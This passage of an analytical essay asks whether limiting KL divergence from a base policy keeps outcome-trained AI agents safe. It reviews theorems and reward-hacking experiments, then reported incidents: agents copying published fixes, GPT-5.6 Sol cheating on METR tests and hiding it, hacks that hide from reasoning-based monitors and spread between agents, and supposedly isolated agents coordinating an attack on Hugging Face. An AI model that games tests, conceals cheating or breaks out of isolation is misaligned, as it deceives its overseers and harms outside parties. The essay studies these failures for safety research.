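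Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on actions, averaged over the steps, can't give such a guarantee. A simplified version of their counterexample has a good state and an inescapable bad state. The base policy moves from good to bad with probability 1% per step, and the new policy with probability 2%. After 100 steps, the new policy has an 87% chance of being in the bad state, compared with 63% for the base policy, although the two differ by only 0.004 nats per step in the good state. If the probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2% and the task lasts 1,000 steps, the chances of ending in the bad state are almost the same, but the divergence per step is ten times smaller. The total divergence is about 0.17 nats in both cases, so the counterexample gives no reason to distrust a cap on the total.

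They tested the idea in simulators, using base policies that were natural for each task. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty coefficient for each method. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
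|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy without a penalty did much worse than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the proxy reward was average speed, and the trained cars blocked a highway on-ramp, which let the cars already on the highway drive faster. Penalizing actions prevented the collapse in all four tasks but brought no real improvement in insulin dosing or pandemic restrictions. Penalizing visited states helped in every task, and in insulin dosing it recovered 86% of the gain available from training on the true reward.

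These are good results for small simulators. They are less convincing as evidence that the method would work for language-model agents, because choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which a developer normally lacks. The chi-squared version tolerated a wider range of coefficients than penalties on actions, which makes this problem less serious. Nobody can calculate the divergence between visited states directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimated it by training a second network to tell the two policies' states apart. The estimate can be wrong, and one variant, a KL penalty on states alone, gave very different results across runs of the traffic task.

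Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in text generation, if each state is all the text so far, the KL divergence between occupancy measures equals the sum of the divergences between actions, with the same discount for later steps. The two are also equal for an agent whose state is its entire transcript, because the environment's probabilities cancel as before. A penalty on visited states therefore differs from a penalty on tokens only when the developer defines states more coarsely, for example as the contents of a file system or the balance of an account. It then ignores differences in wording that leave those things unchanged, which a penalty on tokens can't do. But it also ignores any harm that the developer's definition of a state leaves out.

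The effect of a KL penalty also depends on how developers compute it. According to *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, a popular implementation adds up a separate KL loss for each token. If the program treats the history as fixed when it differentiates these losses, the update leaves out how an early token affects later situations. Training then reduces the divergence within each situation but doesn't discourage the policy from moving into situations where it diverges more.

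### Search that the divergence does not count

An agent can also optimize during an attempt without moving away from its base policy. Suppose a coding agent writes a script that tries a million settings and keeps the one with the highest test score. The script does the search, and its output is part of the environment's responses, which cancel in the KL calculation. If the base policy would have written the same script, the KL divergence is therefore zero, whereas the bound for best-of-n sampling with n equal to one million is 12.8 nats.

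A reasoning model may also search in its written reasoning, by listing twenty plans, estimating how well each would score and carrying out the best. KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy, not how hard the policy optimizes while it works. If the base policy already reasons this way, the search adds nothing to the divergence. If the base policy does it in 10% of attempts and training makes it do so every time, the change adds only 2.3 nats, although the agent now chooses every plan by search.

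Taylor's defence of quantilizers relies on the base distribution rarely building a maximizer. That defence is weaker for coding agents, which routinely write programs that maximize a score. An agent that stays close to human behaviour may usually search for things people would want and stop where a person would, but that depends on the aims and habits of the base policy. A KL limit preserves these whether or not they are good.

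### Full optimization of a fixed objective

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses what happens when nothing limits the optimization. The paper defines a *consequentialist* objective as one that scores only the outcome, as a pass-or-fail verifier does, and not the actions that led to it.

In their model, a designer specifies a proxy reward once. The agent then learns exactly how the environment responds to every policy, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

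- The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot with an untrained network, for instance, falls over and does little harm.
- The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximizes a reward function that contains no information about those preferences. They take this to be far lower, because a capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary score.

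A result is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold between these values. In this model, only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe, because an agent that acts at random can't achieve anything extreme.

One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could add a rule against this once somebody had thought of it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

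The main theorem turns this into a quantity of information. To keep the expected true reward at or above a threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [ V·log(V/u) + (1 − V)·log( (1 − V)/(1 − u) ) ]

bits about the true reward, with logarithms to base 2. Here u is a number slightly above the primordial value. The *attainability* a is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes this chance highest.

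The agent will pick the highest-scoring outcome it can attain, and the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes are attainable. If only one outcome in a billion is, the designer has to identify about a billion safe outcomes to expect that the agent can reach one of them. If the designer identifies fewer, the agent will probably choose an outcome the designer knew nothing about.

With V = 0.5, u = 0.01 and an attainability of one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Collecting that much information would take more than two billion human comparisons at one bit each, but a large collection of text could hold it. Marklund and colleagues reach far higher figures by assuming that it takes terabytes to describe one outcome completely. However, the bound depends on how much information it takes to find some safe outcome, which is close to the size of a complete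 description only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learned that one future of the grid is good would then learn nothing about a future that differs only in the timestamp of a log entry. Reward models are useful because human preferences aren't independent in this way. A second theorem lets similar outcomes share a reward within a group but keeps the groups independent, and it uses the attainability of a group in place of that of a single outcome. To argue that the bound stays large, Marklund and colleagues suppose that all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all. If a group instead contained a billion outcomes, each attainable with a chance of one in a billion independently of the others, at least one would be attainable 63% of the time, and the factor of a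 billion would shrink to 1.6.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result that favours limits. Instead of optimizing fully, the agent chooses a probability distribution over whole policies to maximize expected proxy reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies. However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some penalty strength give an expected true reward above the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law" because too much capability leads to catastrophe, while the right amount gives a result that is both safe and valuable.

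This result formalizes the optimist's hope, but the proof shows only that such a limit exists. It constructs a proxy by adding independent noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward, then shows that a sufficiently small amount of optimization helps. The gain could be tiny, and the proof gives developers no way to choose the strength of the penalty. The penalty also applies once, to the choice of a complete policy, so it resembles a cap on the total divergence of an attempt and doesn't support limiting the average divergence per token instead.

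The theorem's most important assumption is that the agent fully optimizes one fixed objective. An optimist can accept the theorem but deny that practical training comes anywhere near full optimization. Marklund and colleagues list regularization toward a pretrained model and early stopping as ways developers already constrain capability. Because the theorem compares a perfect maximizer with a lightly optimized agent, it doesn't show how quickly the true reward falls in between. It gives developers a good reason to limit optimization, but it isn't evidence that current training has already gone too far.

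The objective can also change during the task. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer could give feedback while the agent works, and that the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of or learn from the environment what the designer wants. This would reduce the information needed in advance, as long as corrections arrive before the agent makes an irreversible mistake.

They also concede that a system deployed with frozen parameters isn't explicitly optimizing an outcome objective, though some researchers worry that it may behave as if it were. An agent that plans and searches within each attempt resembles the theorem's maximizer more than one that repeats habits from training, even if both are equally close to their base policy.

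## What agents trained on outcomes have exploited

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues concerns a perfect maximizer. The agents that developers have trained on outcomes so far fall far short of that, but many have learned to hack their rewards. Three questions help to show what each case implies for the argument from limits:

1. Could the base policy have produced the behaviour with modest probability, say at least once in a thousand attempts?
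2. Did a KL penalty apply during training?
3. Could a penalty have prevented the behaviour and still allowed useful learning?

If the base policy already exploits the reward now and then, keeping the trained policy close to it offers little protection. If an agent was trained without a KL penalty, its exploit isn't a failure of the penalty, though one can still estimate what a penalty would have done.

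### Hackable tasks and sound ones

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on coding tasks with checks that an agent could cheat. Some runs started from the released model, and others from versions that had first gone through character training on a written set of rules, including one never to game an evaluation. Each run had 50 steps of 40 tasks with eight attempts per task, or 16,000 attempts.

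ImpossibleBench measures hacking with coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. No correct solution can pass, so every pass is a hack. The prompt included an instruction to stop and report any flawed tests. On the tasks adapted from programming puzzles, the released model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. One character-trained model went from 0.5% to 52%. Another, which had learned the same rules with a different justification, ended at 13%.

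As a control, they trained the two character-trained models for 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing tasks. The grading program restored the original tests before running them, so editing the tests could not earn a reward. On the same puzzles, the hack rate stayed at 0.5% for one model and reached 6.4% for the other. On impossible tasks adapted from real software projects, both models hacked less than before. The control had only one run per model, and it raised one model's hack rate from 23% to 30% on a set of short, mostly non-coding tasks with gameable grading. Still, it is good evidence that flawed checks caused most of the hacking and that outcome-based training doesn't produce it everywhere.

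In a second experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests only when the request was written as a mathematics problem. The released model gave harmful answers to 8% of such requests before training and 82% after 60 steps. They also tried another trigger, an opening paragraph where the user claims to be one of the model's graders. Before training, the model gave harmful answers to none of the 313 test requests with this opening. After 150 steps, it gave harmful answers to 96% of them, but to under 1% of the same requests without the opening.

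The earlier formula for the least KL divergence shows how little movement these changes require.

| Behaviour | Before | After | Least KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model hacks impossible puzzles | 3% | 38% | 0.69 |
| Released model answers harmful requests written as mathematics | 8% | 82% | 1.6 |
| Character-trained model hacks impossible puzzles | 0.5% | 52% | 2.1 |
| Released model answers harmful requests from a supposed grader | 0 of 313 | 96% | 4.3, if the base rate was 1% |

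The base policy produced the behaviours in the first three rows with modest probability, and may have done so in the last row too. A behaviour with a base rate of one in a thousand has a 73% chance of not appearing in 313 answers, but it would probably appear a few times among the thousands of answers the model writes during training. A short test of the base policy can therefore miss a behaviour that training will reinforce.

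Khursheed and colleagues don't mention a KL penalty in their main text, but one of the usual size would hardly have helped. Suppose a task can be passed only by a hack that the base policy uses 3% of the time, and a pass earns a reward of 1. With a coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy hacks in more than 99% of attempts. Keeping hacking to 10% of attempts would take a coefficient of at least 0.78, about eight times the largest that Liu and colleagues tried. A penalty that strong would also have stopped most useful learning. It would limit an honest solution to 10% of attempts if the base policy used it 3% of the time. A change of wording that added 1.3 nats over a whole attempt, which can include 32 tool calls, would cancel the entire reward for passing.

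Making the base policy better behaved didn't prevent hacking. One character-trained model started with a sixth of the released model's hack rate, but making a behaviour six times rarer adds at most ln 6, or 1.8 nats, to the KL divergence needed to make it common. Khursheed and colleagues also mixed questions about the rules into the hackable training and rewarded answers that followed the rules. Hacking on the impossible tasks did not fall, even though these questions made up about a quarter of the training tokens.

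Character training had some lasting effect outside coding. On the short tasks with gameable grading, the character-trained models still hacked the grading about half as often as the released model did after the same training. The good habits survived best where the new reward didn't conflict with them, as expected if training mostly moves the policy in directions the reward favours.

### Hacks learned from documentation

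A model can also develop a reward hack from its general knowledge of how tests work. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can elicit hacks based on what the model already knows about the testing environment and make them more common.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) built on that set-up in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems for 500 steps of GRPO. The reward came from a weak checker that could be made to pass wrong solutions in three known ways. They used a stricter checker, which did not affect the reward, to identify which passing solutions were correct.

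In one version, the system prompt described the three tricks. All four models learned to use them, and the pass rate rose under the weak checker but stayed near zero under the strict one. Prompts that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. In the other version, the models read synthetic documents about the testing environment before reinforcement learning, and the prompt did not mention hacking. Again, all four models learned to hack, though one learned later and hacked less often. The difficulty of the problems probably contributed, as the earlier table of hack shares suggests.

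The documents in this experiment resemble technical documentation that could appear in a coding model's ordinary pretraining data, so the base policy may already be capable of a hack that it rarely uses. Hu and colleagues describe a reward that combines the pass signal with a bonus for the right format. A KL penalty may also have applied, since GRPO can include one separately from the reward. Such a penalty would restrain an equally rare honest solution as much as the hack.

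A language model judge found that the reasoning accompanying confirmed hacks omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and nearly all cases for the Llama and Gemma models. The models were not explicitly rewarded for concealment. A developer who looks for hacks only in the written reasoning could miss most of them in some models.

The same paper tested whether hacks spread to agents that had not learned them in this training. A second agent received programs that a hacking agent had written for other tasks, chosen because they passed the weak checker, and then wrote its own code. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted confirmed hacks 51.5% of the time after three such programs and 84.9% of the time after ten. GPT-5.5 and most of the open-weight models stayed below 1% throughout. Fewer hacks got through when the coder or a separate agent reviewed the code,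 but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

This experiment changed only the second agent's input and did not train it, so its KL divergence from its original policy was zero. A limit on how far training moves a policy can't prevent this, because the limit preserves whatever the policy already does when it reads a bad example. An agent that works with other agents will read many examples that its developer never checked.

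### Agents that looked up the published fix

Many coding tasks for reinforcement learning come from the history of open-source software. The agent gets an old version of a project and a bug report, and earns a reward if its fix passes the tests. The project's programmers have already fixed the bug, so a correct answer is usually public.

Xiaomi found that its agents looked for that answer. Some installed a newer release of the software and read the corrected code, while others downloaded the repaired file or read the original discussion of the bug. In the excerpts Xiaomi published, the agents described this as an ordinary step in debugging. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour during the training of Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model from another company. Those agents also searched the project's stored history for the finished repair.

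Neither team reports how often the base policy did this, but it was probably fairly often. A programmer would sensibly check whether a newer release had fixed the bug, and a model that imitates programmers should do the same. The behaviour counts as a hack only because the developers wanted the agent to practise working out the repair. Agents in two separate projects found closely matching shortcuts, which also suggests that the shortcut is easy to find from an ordinary base policy.

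Xiaomi's objective has no KL term, and He and colleagues say they used GRPO but not whether they included a penalty. If the base policy looks up the fix in one attempt out of 20, doing so every time requires only 3 nats of KL divergence. A cap below 3 nats would prevent that, but Xiaomi's attempts average 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, so the cap would allow about 0.00002 nats per token and the agent could hardly learn anything.

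Both teams repaired the tasks instead. He et al. hid the project history and blocked network access except to approved services. The fix was practical, since reinforcement learning still raised their model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, from 41.8% to 56.4%. But they don't report how common hacking was before or after the repair, so it's unclear how well it worked.

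To prevent exploits, Xiaomi trained the model before reinforcement learning on examples of recognizing its own faulty reasoning and returning to the task. It also removed leftover files that could reveal the solution, deleted later project history and blocked network access. A separate agent then searched the prepared tasks for remaining exploits and found many that had not appeared in training. Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and searching until the agent found no more.

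During the main run, a grading agent also examined attempts at many of the coding tasks and set the reward to zero when it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer. A reward of zero makes such hacks less likely in future. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts, which could still mean almost 500 in a step of about 25,000 attempts. This figure excludes hacks the grader missed.

Policies can also exploit tests without a leaked answer. When Xiaomi trained policies without the online grader for comparison, they increasingly wrote code that hid errors, loosened input checks or changed settings to suit the tests. Such code can pass the tests and still be bad software. It is also common in human work, so, like flattery, it lies well within the base distribution, and a KL penalty would do little to prevent it. The policies trained with the grader, which gave more credit to the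 better solutions among those that passed, tended to produce smaller and more precise repairs.

### A capability score that depended on counting cheats

Cheating has also affected tests of finished models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, meaning how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

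Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when METR counts cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours when it counts them as successes. R&D World reports a third estimate of 71 hours, from discarding the cheating attempts. Its confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because discarding the attempts removed the data for several long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

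The two main estimates differ by a factor of about 24, even though they are based on the same attempts by the same model. A training program that couldn't detect these cheats would have rewarded all of them. The loss of data on long tasks also suggests that cheating was common on those tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide the cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests…*. Extracting hidden solutions is close to what Xiaomi's agents did. The attempts to hide the cheating are more worrying, because people can't repair a task unless they notice that something went wrong.

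No public data show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would have cheated before reinforcement learning. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed whether it applied a KL penalty or how far training moved the model, so nobody outside the company can calculate what penalty would have been enough to prevent the cheating. For example, if an earlier version cheated once in a thousand attempts, raising the rate to one half would take a KL divergence of at least 2.8 nats. METR's test doesn't establish that outcome-based training caused the cheating, though the training studies make that plausible.

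METR had unusually good access for an outside evaluator, including to the model's raw reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, so it isn't a fully independent account.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation…* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

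Khursheed and colleagues point out that the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning that rewards rule-breaking could contribute to such incidents. This is a reasonable hypothesis, since knowledge of the scorer would help an agent earn reward on many tasks. But neither the researchers' experiment nor METR's finding about motives shows how these agents learned to behave this way.

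How likely the attack was under the base policy depends on whether one considers the individual steps or the whole attack. Probing a server is normal in a cybersecurity exercise, and so is sharing a discovery with a colleague. Hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together is much less likely, even if each step is unremarkable. OpenAI has not disclosed these agents' penalty settings or their distance from the base policy either.

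A limit on each agent's divergence would also have been weaker than it sounds, because divergence adds up across agents. The chain rule applies to a group of agents as it does to tokens, since the environment's response probabilities cancel in the same way. If each of 1,200 agents stays within 0.1 nats of the base policy, the group can still diverge by 120 nats, which is enough to guarantee an outcome that a group of unchanged agents would produce about once in 10^52 attempts. Real agents wouldn't use their divergence so efficiently, but a cap on each agent still gives no useful guarantee about what a thousand agents that can communicate will do together.

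Isolation that worked would have been a more direct protection, because it would have stopped the agents from exchanging messages or reaching a real company, whatever their policies were.

Khursheed and colleagues mention another incident, in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. That argument is usually correct in a test environment, so a policy that behaves just as it does in exercises can do real damage when the target is real.

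### What the cases say about the two readings

These cases give a good deal of support to an optimistic view. Where researchers measured a hack's base rate, it was usually high enough to explain how the hack emerged in training. The agents copied existing repairs or interfered with the tests, as a lazy or unscrupulous programmer might. They did not produce strings of rare tokens or anything like a world covered in smiling faces. Developers' remedies also partly worked, and training on sound tasks produced far less hacking than training on flawed ones.

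However, these remedies give more reason for optimism about careful engineering than for believing that staying near the base policy keeps training safe. Developers reduced the hacking, or at least tried to, with better tests, network isolation and graders that look for cheating. In the one case where the objective is public, the developer used no KL penalty and still kept detected hacks rare.

The sample is also biased towards familiar hacks. Developers can report only what somebody noticed, and people recognize a copied solution more easily than a trick they have never seen. Khursheed and colleagues tested how many hacks three AI monitors would catch if each wrongly flagged 2% of honest attempts. On the impossible tasks from real software projects, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the released model's, mostly because the models hacked on different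 tasks. On the 70 tasks where every model hacked, the monitors did about equally well against each model. A low rate of detected hacks may therefore partly mean that the remaining hacks are on tasks where monitors are weak.

The critic's reading fits the serious incidents better. Like the sycophantic GPT-4o update, they involved behaviour that a model could arrive at without producing anything bizarre. An agent's access matters much more than how close its policy is to the base model. If the agent exploits a task in a sandbox, a developer can delete the attempt, repair the task and train again, but an agent with access to another company's servers may do harm before anyone notices the problem.

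The critic has less evidence that current training reaches extreme optima, or that frontier agents have moved unusually far from their base policies. The laboratories could make this clearer without publishing their training methods by running the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning on the tasks where the finished model cheated, and reporting both cheating rates. If the earlier checkpoint never cheated in a thousand attempts, its true rate would probably be below about 0.3%. If it cheated regularly, no one could have expected a limit on distance from that checkpoint to prevent the behaviour.
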